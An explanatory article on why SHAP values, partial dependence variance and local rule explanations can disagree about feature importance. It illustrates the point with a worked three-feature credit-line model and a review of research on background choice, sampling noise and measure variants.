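# Why SHAP values, partial dependence and local rules can disagree about which features matter

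## What does it mean to say that a feature matters to a model?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes several facts about a case, such as a person's age or payment history, and returns a prediction, such as a patient's risk of illness or the sum a bank should lend to an applicant. Those facts are the model's features. Large models combine their features in ways that nobody can follow by reading the formula, so researchers have built methods to explain them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) dates the boom in this work to about 2015.

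People who use SHAP, partial dependence or local rules usually want a ranking of features by importance, and all three methods can supply one. SHAP credits each feature with a share of each prediction. Partial dependence traces the model's average prediction as one feature varies. Local rules are short sets of conditions that are nearly always enough to determine a prediction. For the same model, each method may rank a different feature first. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), practitioners said that two explanations disagree when their top features differ, and 18 of the 25 participants also paid close attention to the order among the top features.

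### A model small enough to know completely

An imaginary lender sets credit lines, in thousands, from three yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has a job, whether the applicant has a good payment history, and whether the applicant offers collateral (property that the lender can seize if the debt goes unpaid). An unemployed applicant starts at 0, an employed applicant with a bad payment history at 1, and an employed applicant with a good one at 9. Collateral adds 30 to any of these. The lender approves every application with a line above 0.5. With E, H and C for employment, history and collateral, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, the whole model is

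credit line = E × (1 + 8H) + 30C

Of the applicants, 80% have a job, 50% have a good payment history and 2% offer collateral. The three features are independent of one another. Only six outcomes are possible.

| Employed | Payment history | Collateral | Credit line (thousands) | Decision | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | No | 0 | Refuse | 19.6% |
| Yes | Bad | No | 1 | Approve | 39.2% |
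| Yes | Good | No | 9 | Approve | 39.2% |
| No | Either | Yes | 30 | Approve | 0.4% |
| Yes | Bad | Yes | 31 | Approve | 0.8% |
| Yes | Good | Yes | 39 | Approve | 0.8% |

A good payment history adds 8 to the model's output for an employed applicant and nothing for an unemployed one. This is an interaction, an effect that depends on two or more features together. Collateral adds 30 for every applicant, so it has only a main effect, which is the average effect of a feature by itself.

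The credit line is the model's score, its numerical output. The lender compares the score with the threshold of 0.5 to get the class, which is approval or refusal. Payment history matters a good deal to the score, which it changes for every employed applicant, but it doesn't matter to the class because changing it would not move anyone in the table from refusal to approval or back.

Ordinary statistical models show the same effect less starkly. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports a simulation with a million samples in which the relative importance of two features could depend on whether the output being explained was the log-odds (the raw score of a logistic model), the probability computed from it, or the yes-or-no decision. Log-odds and probability gave the same importances when the log-odds varied little from case to case, but when they varied a lot, the importances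 for the probability matched those for the decision instead.

### What an explanation has to settle first

All three methods explain a trained model without changing it. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) calls such explanations post-hoc and distinguishes them from models that are transparent by design.

A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the line of 9 that a particular applicant received, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole population. SHAP values and local rules are local and partial dependence is global, so comparing the three requires a conversion. For SHAP, the usual conversion is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a feature's share over all cases. For rules, one can use the fraction of cases whose rule mentions the feature.

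Partial dependence is already global, but it must be converted into a measure of importance before it can rank features. Molnar and colleagues distinguish feature importance, which ranks features, from feature effect, which describes how the prediction changes as a feature changes, and they list partial dependence plots under effects. Partial dependence variance makes the conversion by measuring the spread of the curve. These conversions are also choices, and they may affect the ranking.

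A feature's contribution also depends on what the case is compared with. To measure how much payment history contributed to a line of 9, we need to know what the line would have been with other values of payment history. The population that supplies these values is called the background distribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the choice of background as a question, "Compared to what?" *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the background as part of the quantity that SHAP estimates, so a different background can make a different number correct.

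American credit rules leave this choice to the lender. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, which covers the notices lenders send to applicants, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal but may choose among methods for finding them. Acceptable methods include comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with everyone who applied.

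Those two comparisons give different results on the credit-line model. An unemployed applicant with a bad payment history and no collateral differs only in employment from the people who just pass, with a line of 1. Compared with the whole population, where half have a good history and a few have collateral, the same applicant falls short on all three features. The background for the credit-line model is the whole population of applicants.

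In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sorted 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, by how each one removes a feature from the model, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises the feature's influence. They argue that the differences between methods often amount to "minor, interchangeable design choices". These choices may well be minor mathematically, but even one can change which feature ranks first, and some readers look only at that.

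### Three readings of "matters most"

Suppose three people ask the lender which feature matters most. One manages the complaints desk, where applicants ask why they did not get the same credit line as someone else. To her, the most important feature is the one that best explains the differences between individual lines. Nearly everybody has a line of 0, 1 or 9 and a handful have 30 or more, so an answer has to measure each feature's contribution to each applicant's line, then combine the results across applicants. SHAP does this. It takes the difference between each applicant's line and the average line, and divides it among the three features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

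The treasurer has to fund the lending and isn't concerned with individual applicants, so he wants to know which feature moves the average credit line most when it varies. If every applicant had collateral, the average would rise by almost 30, but hardly any applicants have it, so its importance depends on how much that rarity counts. Partial dependence variance measures what the treasurer wants to know. To compute it, we set a feature to each of its values for the whole population, average the lines each time, and measure how widely the averages spread, weighting each by how common its value is.

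A feature can also matter because it settles the model's decision in a particular case. Methods that produce local rules search for conditions that are true of the case and under which the model almost always gives the same class. If a model approves applicants who have a job, whatever their payment history and collateral, having a job is such a condition. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes one kind of local rule, the anchor, as a box around the case in the space of possible inputs, where most points in the box have the same label. The rule's precision is the share of points in the box with that label, and its coverage is the share of all cases that fall inside the box.

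*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, draws a similar distinction between rules and credit shares from its case studies. The number of rules that mention a feature reflects how much the model depends on it to separate the classes, while an attribution such as a SHAP value reflects how much the feature moves a prediction towards or away from a class. Both can be called importance, and a feature can be high in one and low in the other.

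*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) takes a different approach from these three readings and defines when a feature is irrelevant. Under one of its definitions, a feature is irrelevant if changing it while holding the others fixed never changes the output. Otherwise, its relevance is the largest change it can produce. For the credit line, that is 9 for employment, 8 for payment history and 30 for collateral. Whether a feature matters to the score at all therefore has a single answer, which can be read from the table, and all three features do. Which one matters most depends on the measure chosen. The largest possible change is one such measure, but it ignores how rarely anyone offers collateral.

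Every reading so far concerns the model, so even a perfect explanation of the lender's formula would not show whether people with good payment histories really are safer borrowers. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) gives an example from genetics. To a scientist, correlated genes that carry the same information about a disease are equally important, but an engineer's model may use only some of them and still predict accurately.

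### One model explained several ways, and several models

The credit-line model's formula and the proportions of applicants are known exactly, and with only three features, anyone can calculate all three explanations without sampling. If the explanations rank different features first, the reason cannot be that we don't know how the model works.

Hwang and colleagues give the example of Alice, an applicant whom a credit model refuses. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same model and application instead ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest. These two runs of the same method disagree because the software estimates SHAP values from random samples, and calculating the values exactly removes the disagreement.

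Methods can disagree even when most of the uncertainty about the model has been removed. Raskutti and colleagues built ten artificial data-generating mechanisms with eighteen features each, and in nearly all their tests they took predictions from the true function instead of a fitted one. In one mechanism, the features came in pairs of near-copies, and the function used both members of each pair. Partial dependence variance gave the copies high importance. A method that drops one feature at a time and measures the loss of accuracy gave each of them little importance, because the remaining copy made up for the missing one. The second method has to fit new models, which adds some estimation error, but the results differ mainly because the two methods measure different things.

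Sarpong and Commey turn this into a principle for methods that credit features with shares of a prediction. If two methods differ in their assumptions, such as the reference they compare a case with, then "disagreement under different choices reflects the choices, not the model." This goes slightly too far, because the same two methods may agree on one model and disagree on another, so the disagreement must also depend on the model. But the principle does rule out the inference people are most likely to draw from a disagreement, that one of the methods is wrong about the model.

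A separate problem arises when the method stays the same but the model changes. Suppose a second lender gives a line of 1 to anyone with a job or collateral and 0 to everyone else. This lender approves the same people as the first but does not use payment history. SHAP attributes part of the first lender's scores to payment history and none of the second's. Both results are correct because they describe different functions.

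Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this happens. Over 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons between models that predicted the same classes, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP values fell below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. The models in a pair could still differ in their scores, as the two lenders do. Tree-based models largely agreed with one another, but agreement dropped when one model was tree-based and the other linear. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) gives a smaller example, in which SHAP rankings from four models of the Boston dataset varied considerably even in their top two features.

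Thackshanaramana calls the two problems "orthogonal questions". One is which method to trust for a single model, and the other is whether an explanation would still hold for a different model that predicts equally well.

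## How much of each prediction does a feature account for?

The manager of the complaints desk has to explain individual credit lines. An employed applicant with a good payment history and no collateral gets a line of 9, while the average over all applicants is 4.6. SHAP divides the difference of 4.4 among the three features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which uses a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a game's payoff among its players. In SHAP, the features replace the players and the prediction replaces the payoff.

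### Sharing out one credit line

A coalition is a set of features whose values we take as known, so three features make eight coalitions. The coalition's value is the prediction we expect if we know only those facts about the applicant and the other features vary as they do in the population. If we know nothing, we expect the average line of 4.6. If we know only that the applicant has a job, we expect 1 + 8 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.02 = 5.6, because half of all applicants have a good history and 2% offer collateral.

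| What we know about the applicant | Expected credit line (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6 |
| Employed | 5.6 |
| Good history | 7.8 |
| No collateral | 4.0 |
| Employed, good history | 9.6 |
| Employed, no collateral | 5.0 |
| Good history, no collateral | 7.2 |
| All three | 9.0 |

A feature's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in the expected line when we add the feature. Employment contributes 1.0 if we know nothing else (4.6 to 5.6) but 1.8 if we already know the payment history is good (7.8 to 9.6). The contribution therefore depends on the order in which we learn the facts, and we have no good reason to prefer one order.

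The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, of which three features have six. In half of them we learn about employment before history, so employment contributes 1.0 and history 4.0. In the other half history comes first and contributes 3.2, which leaves 1.8 for employment. The averages are 1.4 for employment and 3.6 for history. The lack of collateral lowers the expected line by 0.6 whenever we learn of it, so the full account of this applicant's line is

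4.6 + 1.4 + 3.6 − 0.6 = 9

For a model with n features, the share of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ w(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. v(S) is the value of S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight w(S) is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. For employment, this gives 1/3 × 1.0 + 1/6 × 1.8 + 1/6 × 1.0 + 1/3 × 1.8, which is again 1.4.

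Each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Models built from decision trees are an exception. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents a method that follows all the coalitions down a tree at once, and reports that it explained a model of 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. For other models, the usual software evaluates a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted regression to the results.

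### What the axioms demand

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency means the shares add up to the whole difference, here 4.4. Symmetry means two features that contribute the same amount to every coalition get the same share. The dummy axiom means a feature that never contributes anything gets a share of zero. Linearity means a feature's share in the sum of two models is the sum of its shares in each, so we can work out the collateral part of the lender's formula separately from the rest.

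We can use our applicant to illustrate the proof that only one rule satisfies these conditions. We first split the table of coalition values into pieces, each of which appears only once we know every feature in a particular group. Knowing employment adds 1.0, knowing history adds 3.2, and knowing collateral adds −0.6. Knowing both employment and history adds a further 0.8. The dummy axiom keeps each piece within its group, efficiency and symmetry divide it equally among the group's members, and linearity lets us add up the pieces. Employment and history therefore each get 0.4 of the extra 0.8, for totals of 1.4 and 3.6.

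Lundberg and colleagues tested whether people find equal division natural. They showed 34 participants a small tree in which a person with both fever and cough had a disease risk of 80, compared with an average of 20. They then asked participants to divide the 60-point difference between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, though some participants gave more points to one symptom.

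The same paper shows that using a single order can rank features wrongly. Suppose the model adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, so that cough now has the larger effect. An older method, which introduces the features only in the order the tree uses them, credits fever with more than cough. Averaging over both orders gives 35 to cough and 30 to fever.

Lundberg and Lee derived Shapley's rule from a different list of conditions and took symmetry to be redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use a counterexample to show that the list must include symmetry. In it, a model multiplies three features that are each 0 or 1, and all three are 1 in the case being explained, although a 1 is rare. A rule that always introduces the features in the same order meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions, but it gives almost all the credit to whichever feature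 comes last.

### From one applicant to the whole population

To rank the features for the lender's whole business, we repeat the calculation for every kind of applicant.

| Employed | Payment history | Share of applicants | SHAP value of employment | SHAP value of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Good | 40% | +1.4 | +3.6 |
| Yes | Bad | 40% | +0.6 | −3.6 |
| No | Good | 10% | −5.6 | +1.6 |
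| No | Bad | 10% | −2.4 | −1.6 |

Collateral has a SHAP value of +29.4 for the 2% of applicants who offer it and −0.6 for the 98% who don't, whatever their other features.

If we simply averaged each column over the population we would get zero, because SHAP values measure departures from the average prediction. The usual solution is to drop the signs first. Mean absolute SHAP is then

- payment history: 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 3.2
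- employment: 0.4 × 1.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 5.6 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 1.6
- collateral: 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 29.4 = 1.18

By this measure payment history matters most to the credit line, employment matters half as much, and collateral comes last.

### What the average leaves out

Dropping the signs removes the direction of the effect. A lender who rewarded bad payment histories instead of good ones would get the same importances. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove that a feature can have the highest mean absolute SHAP in a model even though the best straight line through the predictions has a slope of zero for it. In their example, the prediction depends on the square of the feature, whose values lie symmetrically around zero. They recommend printing regression coefficients beside the SHAP ranking, along with a measure of how well the straight line fits.

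The manager also couldn't tell from collateral's 1.18 alone whether collateral changes every prediction a little or a few predictions a lot. Half of the 1.18 comes from the few applicants who have collateral, and half comes from the many who lose 0.6 for lacking it.

The average can also rank features wrongly for a whole group. Among unemployed applicants, mean absolute SHAP is 4.0 for employment and 1.6 for payment history, the opposite of the order for all applicants. Unemployed applicants are a fifth of the total, and the lender refuses nearly all of them, so they are the most likely to want an explanation.

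Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten machine-learning developers and found that all ten used the standard ranking somewhere in their work, although some knew of its problems with rare features. The study compares the mean absolute value with three other summaries of the same SHAP values. The range is the distance from a feature's lowest SHAP value to its highest. The typical range is the distance from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The third is the fraction of cases in which a feature ranks among the top three. The credit-line model has only three features, so the table below instead counts how often each one comes first.

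| Summary of the SHAP values | Employment | Payment history | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.18 |
| Range | 7.0 | 7.2 | 30.0 |
| Typical range | 7.0 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Share of applicants for whom it ranks first | 19.6% | 78.4% | 2.0% |

Collateral ranks either far ahead of the other features or last, depending on the summary, even though the SHAP values are the same in every row.

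Okeson and colleagues found similar shifts in models of real data. One model used the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP value but second by range, because a few people had extremely large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute SHAP value, at 0.73, compared with 0.43 for hours worked per week. But capital gain was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked.

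The other model used data from NHANES, a US health study, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count had a large typical range. The white count therefore seems to matter for a sizeable group of people, while a few outliers may explain the red count's large range.

Seven of the developers then worked through these models, first with the standard ranking and afterwards with all four. Five looked for features whose rank changed and tried to find out why. One traced capital gain's high rank to outliers. Another noticed a group of patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and probably meant the data was missing or mistyped. The extra rankings also made people less certain, and one developer was "not sure which one to trust". The study shows that comparing rankings sometimes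 turns up errors, but seven participants are too few to establish how often.

### Several Shapley values for one prediction

Once every coalition has a value, the axioms allow only one way to divide the difference. They do not determine those values, and Sundararajan and Najmi list several ways researchers have defined them, which "give very different results, rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". "Meaningless" is too strong, since the theorem still rules out other divisions based on the same coalition values, but it doesn't establish which values the complaints desk should use.

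The simplest alternative to a population average is a single reference case, also called a baseline. Suppose we compare our applicant with somebody who has no job, a bad history and no collateral, and whose line is therefore 0. Employment now gets 5 of the difference of 9 and history gets 4, so employment ranks first. If the reference case is instead an employed applicant with a bad history, whose line is 1, history gets the whole difference of 8 and employment gets nothing.

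Sundararajan and Najmi prefer this approach, which they call Baseline Shapley, and prove that it is the only method that satisfies a longer list of axioms stated for the model itself. A baseline can also make an explanation more useful to the person who receives it. If the baseline matches a refused applicant on age and everything else the applicant can't change, only features the applicant can change receive credit. But someone has to choose the baseline, and Sundararajan and Najmi concede that sometimes no choice is compelling. In that case they suggest averaging over many baselines drawn from the data.

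Using a population average still leaves another choice to make. Suppose a lender receives reports from two credit bureaus, A and B, which always agree. It sets the credit line at 8 if A's report is good and 0 if it is bad, without using B's report. Half of all applicants have good reports, so the average line is 4, and an applicant with good reports gets 4 more than average. How we divide that difference between A and B depends on the line we expect when we know only B's report.

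Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, keeps B's report at good and draws A's report from the whole population. The expected line stays at 4, so B never contributes and gets 0, while A gets 4.

Conditional SHAP draws A's report only from applicants who have a good report from B. These applicants all have a good report from A too, so the expected line is already 8. Whichever report we learn first contributes 4 and the other contributes nothing. Averaged over both orders, A and B get 2 each, even though the model doesn't use B's report.

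The two versions give the same SHAP values when the features are independent, as they are in the credit-line model. Real features are rarely independent. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. Conditional SHAP still gave credit to the other seven. They point out that this could mislead a fairness audit, because conditional SHAP may credit a feature that a lender deliberately kept out of its model and lead people to think the model uses it.

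They found another problem when they calculated conditional SHAP directly from the data. Finely measured features, such as blood test results, rarely take exactly the same value twice. If every value is unique, one value is enough to identify a patient, so whichever feature comes first in an order gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature an equal share, even if the model barely uses it. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the shares then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

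Interventional SHAP also has a weakness. To calculate the shares of A and B, it has to run the model on applicants who don't exist, with a good report from one bureau and a bad report from the other. This does no harm with a formula as simple as this one, but a complicated model wasn't trained on such cases, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the interventional version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They think leaving a feature out should mean intervening on the model's input, so the other features should keep their ordinary distribution. Lundberg and Lee had justified SHAP with conditional expectations and used interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and that researchers were mistaken to try to improve it.

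Interventional SHAP intervenes only on the model's inputs. As *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out, it ignores any causal relations among the features in the real world, such as an effect of losing a job on payment history. The paper calls Shapley values that account for such effects "causal".

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither version is right in general. If we want to know what the lender's formula uses, the interventional answer is better, because changing B's report alone would never change anyone's credit line. If we want to know which facts about applicants go together with high credit lines, B's report is as informative as A's and should get equal attribution.

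Researchers still disagree about whether the marginal or conditional version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of the widely used software default to the marginal version, but the choice is "not a settled matter". Without further details, a reader can't be sure which version a table of SHAP values reports.

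A feature's SHAP value depends on the whole population. If half of all applicants offered collateral instead of 2%, our applicant's SHAP value for collateral would go from −0.6 to −15, and collateral would rank first, although the formula and the applicant are the same. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, object to this dependence and want to change what SHAP measures. Their method keeps Shapley's weights but draws the unknown features from a bell curve centred on the case. It credits each feature with how much knowing its value reduces the variance of the predictions.

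VARSHAP therefore measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes around the case. A doctor may want to know this about a patient's blood pressure. It wouldn't help the complaints desk much, because the shares no longer add up to the difference between an applicant's line and the average, and a yes-or-no feature such as employment has no nearby values to try.

Sarpong and Commey review the known methods of dividing a prediction among features and conclude, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They propose a checklist of ten items for authors to report, so that readers know what the shares mean.

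### Sampling noise

None of these choices involves chance, whereas the two contradictory explanations of Alice's refusal differed only because of random sampling.

To measure this noise, Hwang and colleagues kept the trained model and the case fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a different random background of 100 cases. For one type of neural network, the feature that led on average also led in about 96 to 97% of runs on two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, but in only 70.2% of runs on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. On that dataset, two runs on the same borrower had different leading features 42.9% of the time.

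The SHAP values themselves changed very little between runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the rankings changed because the leading features had nearly equal values, so a small error could swap them. Confident predictions did not always have stable rankings, and on the borrower data some models gave less stable explanations for them than for uncertain predictions.

A larger background sample reduces the noise but makes the computation slower. One shortcut is to group similar cases and use one representative of each group instead of a random sample. The results then hardly change from run to run, but they estimate a different quantity because the representatives make up a different population.

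Hwang and colleagues compared both approaches with SHAP values based on all the training data and counted how often the top three features differed by more than a reference level for random variation. For a decision tree on the borrower data, the difference exceeded that level in 89% of comparisons with the summaries and 6% with the random samples.

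## How far does the average prediction move when one feature varies?

The treasurer wants to know how the average credit line would change if the applicants changed. To answer this for collateral, we can run the model on every applicant twice, first as if nobody offered collateral and then as if everybody did. The average line is 4 in the first run and 34 in the second. These two averages are the partial dependence of the credit line on collateral. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence plots in 2001 to show how a complicated model responds to one feature.

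### Setting one feature for everyone

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, describe the calculation in three steps. We copy the data and give the feature the same value in every row, run the model on the copy, and average the predictions. Each further value of the feature gives another point on a curve. For n cases, the height of the curve at the value v is

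PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other features of case i)

where f is the model and the sum runs over all n cases. A yes-or-no feature has only two points.

| Feature | Average line if it is "no" for everyone | Average line if it is "yes" for everyone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Good payment history | 1.4 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Collateral | 4.0 | 34.0 | 30.0 |

Three of these averages are the expected credit lines from the SHAP calculation for an applicant with a job (5.6), a good history (7.8) or no collateral (4.0). The others are calculated the same way. For example, if nobody had a job, the only money lent would be 30 to each of the 2% of applicants with collateral, an average of 0.6 per applicant.

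A feature such as income can take thousands of values, and each one requires another pass over the whole dataset. Programs therefore often calculate the curve only at selected values, called the grid. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) lists the common choices as evenly spaced points, values picked at random from the data, and quantiles, which divide the cases into groups of equal size.

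*Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. The curve for temperature rises until about 20 degrees Celsius, flattens, and drops slightly around 30. Like SHAP values, the curve describes the model and not necessarily the real world. The treasurer should therefore be careful with the figure of 34, which assumes that the lender would keep its formula if everyone offered collateral.

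### From a curve to a number

If the curve is flat, changing the feature does not change the average prediction. Greenwell and colleagues therefore measure a feature's importance by how far its curve is from flat. For a continuous feature, they take the standard deviation of the curve's heights. For a categorical feature, such as a neighbourhood, they subtract the lowest height from the highest and divide by four. This gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation, because about 95% of values in a normal distribution lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so the range is roughly four standard deviations wide.

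The name partial dependence variance comes from the software company Seldon, whose Python library Alibi includes the method. Despite the name, both formulas give a standard deviation or an estimate of one.

For the credit-line model, we weight each point on the curve by the share of applicants who have that value. Collateral's curve is then at 4 for 98% of applicants and at 34 for 2%. Its average is 4.6, the same as the average credit line, and its standard deviation is √(0.98 × 0.6² + 0.02 × 29.4²) = 4.2. The same calculation gives

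- collateral: 4.2
- payment history: 3.2
- employment: 2.0

So the treasurer's most important feature is collateral, which mean absolute SHAP ranked last.

Global sensitivity analysis, which studies how the inputs of a computer simulation affect its output, uses closely related figures. When the inputs are independent, it splits the variance of the output into main effects and interactions, as Zhu and Apley (2025) explain in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*. The square of each figure above is that feature's main effect. The three squares add up to 31.9, while the variance of all credit lines is 34.4. The remaining 2.6 is the interaction between employment and payment history, which doesn't appear in either feature's curve.

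Sensitivity analysts also use a total effect, which counts a feature's interactions along with its main effect. Including interactions raises history from 10.2 to 12.8 and employment from 4.0 to 6.6. Collateral stays at 17.6 because it has no interactions. The order is the same because the interaction is small. In a model with mostly interaction effects, a feature could have a nearly flat partial dependence curve and still affect many predictions.

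### How much a rare value should count

Greenwell and colleagues' formula for continuous features counts each distinct value once, without weighting it by the number of cases that have it. This is the same as counting cases if every case has its own value. It makes a large difference for collateral, which has only two distinct values, one of them rare. If we count each distinct value once, the figures become 21.2 for collateral, 4.5 for payment history and 3.5 for employment.

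Collateral ranks first under both versions, but only narrowly under the weighted one. If 1% of applicants offered collateral instead of 2%, its weighted figure would fall to 3.0, below payment history's 3.2. Its unweighted figure would stay at 21.2, even if only one applicant in the population had collateral. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* lists this among the drawbacks of the unweighted measure.

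An evenly spaced grid can cause the same trouble with continuous features. Suppose nearly all applicants earn between 20,000 and 100,000 a year and one earns a million. If we place five points evenly between the lowest and highest incomes, four of them lie above 250,000, where there is only one applicant. The importance of income then depends mostly on how the model treats incomes that almost nobody has.

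Software packages offer different ways to handle this. *Variable Importance Plots* (Greenwell and Boehmke, 2020) presents the R package vip, which uses the two original formulas by default. The package's manual page, *vi_firm*, explains how to replace them with another measure of spread, such as one less sensitive to outliers. Alibi uses the same two formulas. According to Seldon's *PartialDependenceVariance*, users can ask for an evenly spaced grid when a feature has many values, and can cut the grid off at chosen percentiles to leave out the extremes. Cutting off the grid would solve the problem of the millionaire but not the problem with collateral, because the option doesn't apply to a feature with only two values.

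Another R package, effectplots, does weight the points. Its manual page, *effect_importance* (2025), describes the measure as a variance weighted by the number of cases at each point. The source code in *R/importance.R* (2025) shows that the program never takes the square root of this variance.

| How we measure the spread of the curve | Employment | Payment history | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
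| Standard deviation, weighted by frequency | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Standard deviation, each value counted once (vip and Alibi, numerical features) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 21.2 |
| Quarter of the range (vip and Alibi, categorical features) | 1.25 | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| Variance, weighted by frequency (effectplots) | 4.0 | 10.2 | 17.6 |

All four rows have the same order, although collateral's lead over payment history ranges from about a third to nearly five times. A user can accidentally change the order by using different rows for different features. Suppose the lender's data stores employment as 0 or 1 and payment history as "good" or "bad". A program that applies the second row to numbers and the third to categories would give employment 3.5 and payment history 1.6. Employment would rank higher only because it is stored as a number and payment history as a word.

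### Tests with a known answer

Greenwell and colleagues first tried the measure on a linear model, where each feature's importance is already known. They simulated 1,000 cases from Y = 1 + 3X₁ − 5X₂ with a little noise, drawing both features uniformly between 0 and 1. The importances were 0.90 for X₁ and 1.48 for X₂, although the paper swaps their labels. Their ratio is 1.65, close to the 1.67 ratio of the coefficients' sizes, 5 and 3.

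The second test used a benchmark that Friedman designed, with ten independent features drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Only the first five affect the outcome:

Y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

Greenwell and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 simulated cases and compared partial dependence variance with two older methods, which calculate importance from the network's connection weights. Both older methods ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. One placed x₈ above x₅, and the other placed x₁₀ above x₂. Partial dependence variance ranked the five relevant features highest.

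Since we know the formula, we can also calculate the value the measure should give and compare it with an estimate. Greenwell and Boehmke published figures for a different type of model, fitted to 500 cases from the same benchmark.

| Feature | Exact value from the formula | Estimate from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| x₄ | 2.89 | 2.93 |
| x₁ | 2.17 | 2.04 |
| x₂ | 2.17 | 2.05 |
| x₃ | 1.49 | 1.38 |
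| x₅ | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| x₆ to x₁₀ | 0 | 0.06 to 0.18 |

The estimates are good, and the useless features are far below the rest. But x₃ and x₅ are so close that a small error in the model swaps them, as it did here. Seldon's *Feature importance and feature interaction based on partial dependece variance* repeats the benchmark with a neural network and finds x₃ ahead of x₅.

This benchmark is fairly easy for the measure because the features are independent, their values are evenly spread so none is rare, and every feature that matters has a clear effect on the average prediction. The results show that the measure works under those conditions. Data with rare values, such as applicants who offer collateral, or with correlated features, such as scores from two credit bureaus that nearly always agree, would be a harder test.

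Greenwell and colleagues also adapted the measure to detect interactions, by calculating the importance of one feature separately at each value of another and checking how much the result varies. In the credit-line model, payment history has an importance of 4 among employed applicants and 0 among unemployed ones, which reveals an interaction between payment history and employment. On Friedman's benchmark, this method identified x₁ and x₂, the only pair that interacts, while an established alternative gave its highest scores to pairs of useless features. But the method can miss interactions. Seldon gives the example of a model that returns 1 if two features have the same sign and 0 if they don't. Changing the sign of one feature reverses the direction of the other's effect but not its size, so the method finds no interaction.

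### Tests on houses and aircraft wings

On real data nobody knows the right ranking, so the best available check is whether different methods agree. Greenwell and colleagues trained a model made of many decision trees on house sales in Ames, Iowa. Such models have a built-in measure of importance, based on how much each feature improves the trees. This measure and the one based on partial dependence both put the overall quality of the house, the neighbourhood and the living area above ground in the top three, but with second and third place swapped.

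The measure is more useful for models that have no built-in ranking. Greenwell and colleagues built a model that predicts from the outputs of two of their Ames models. Those two models had their own importance scores, but there was no sensible way to merge the scores into a ranking for the combined model. Partial dependence needs only predictions, so it worked as before, and the same three features ranked highest.

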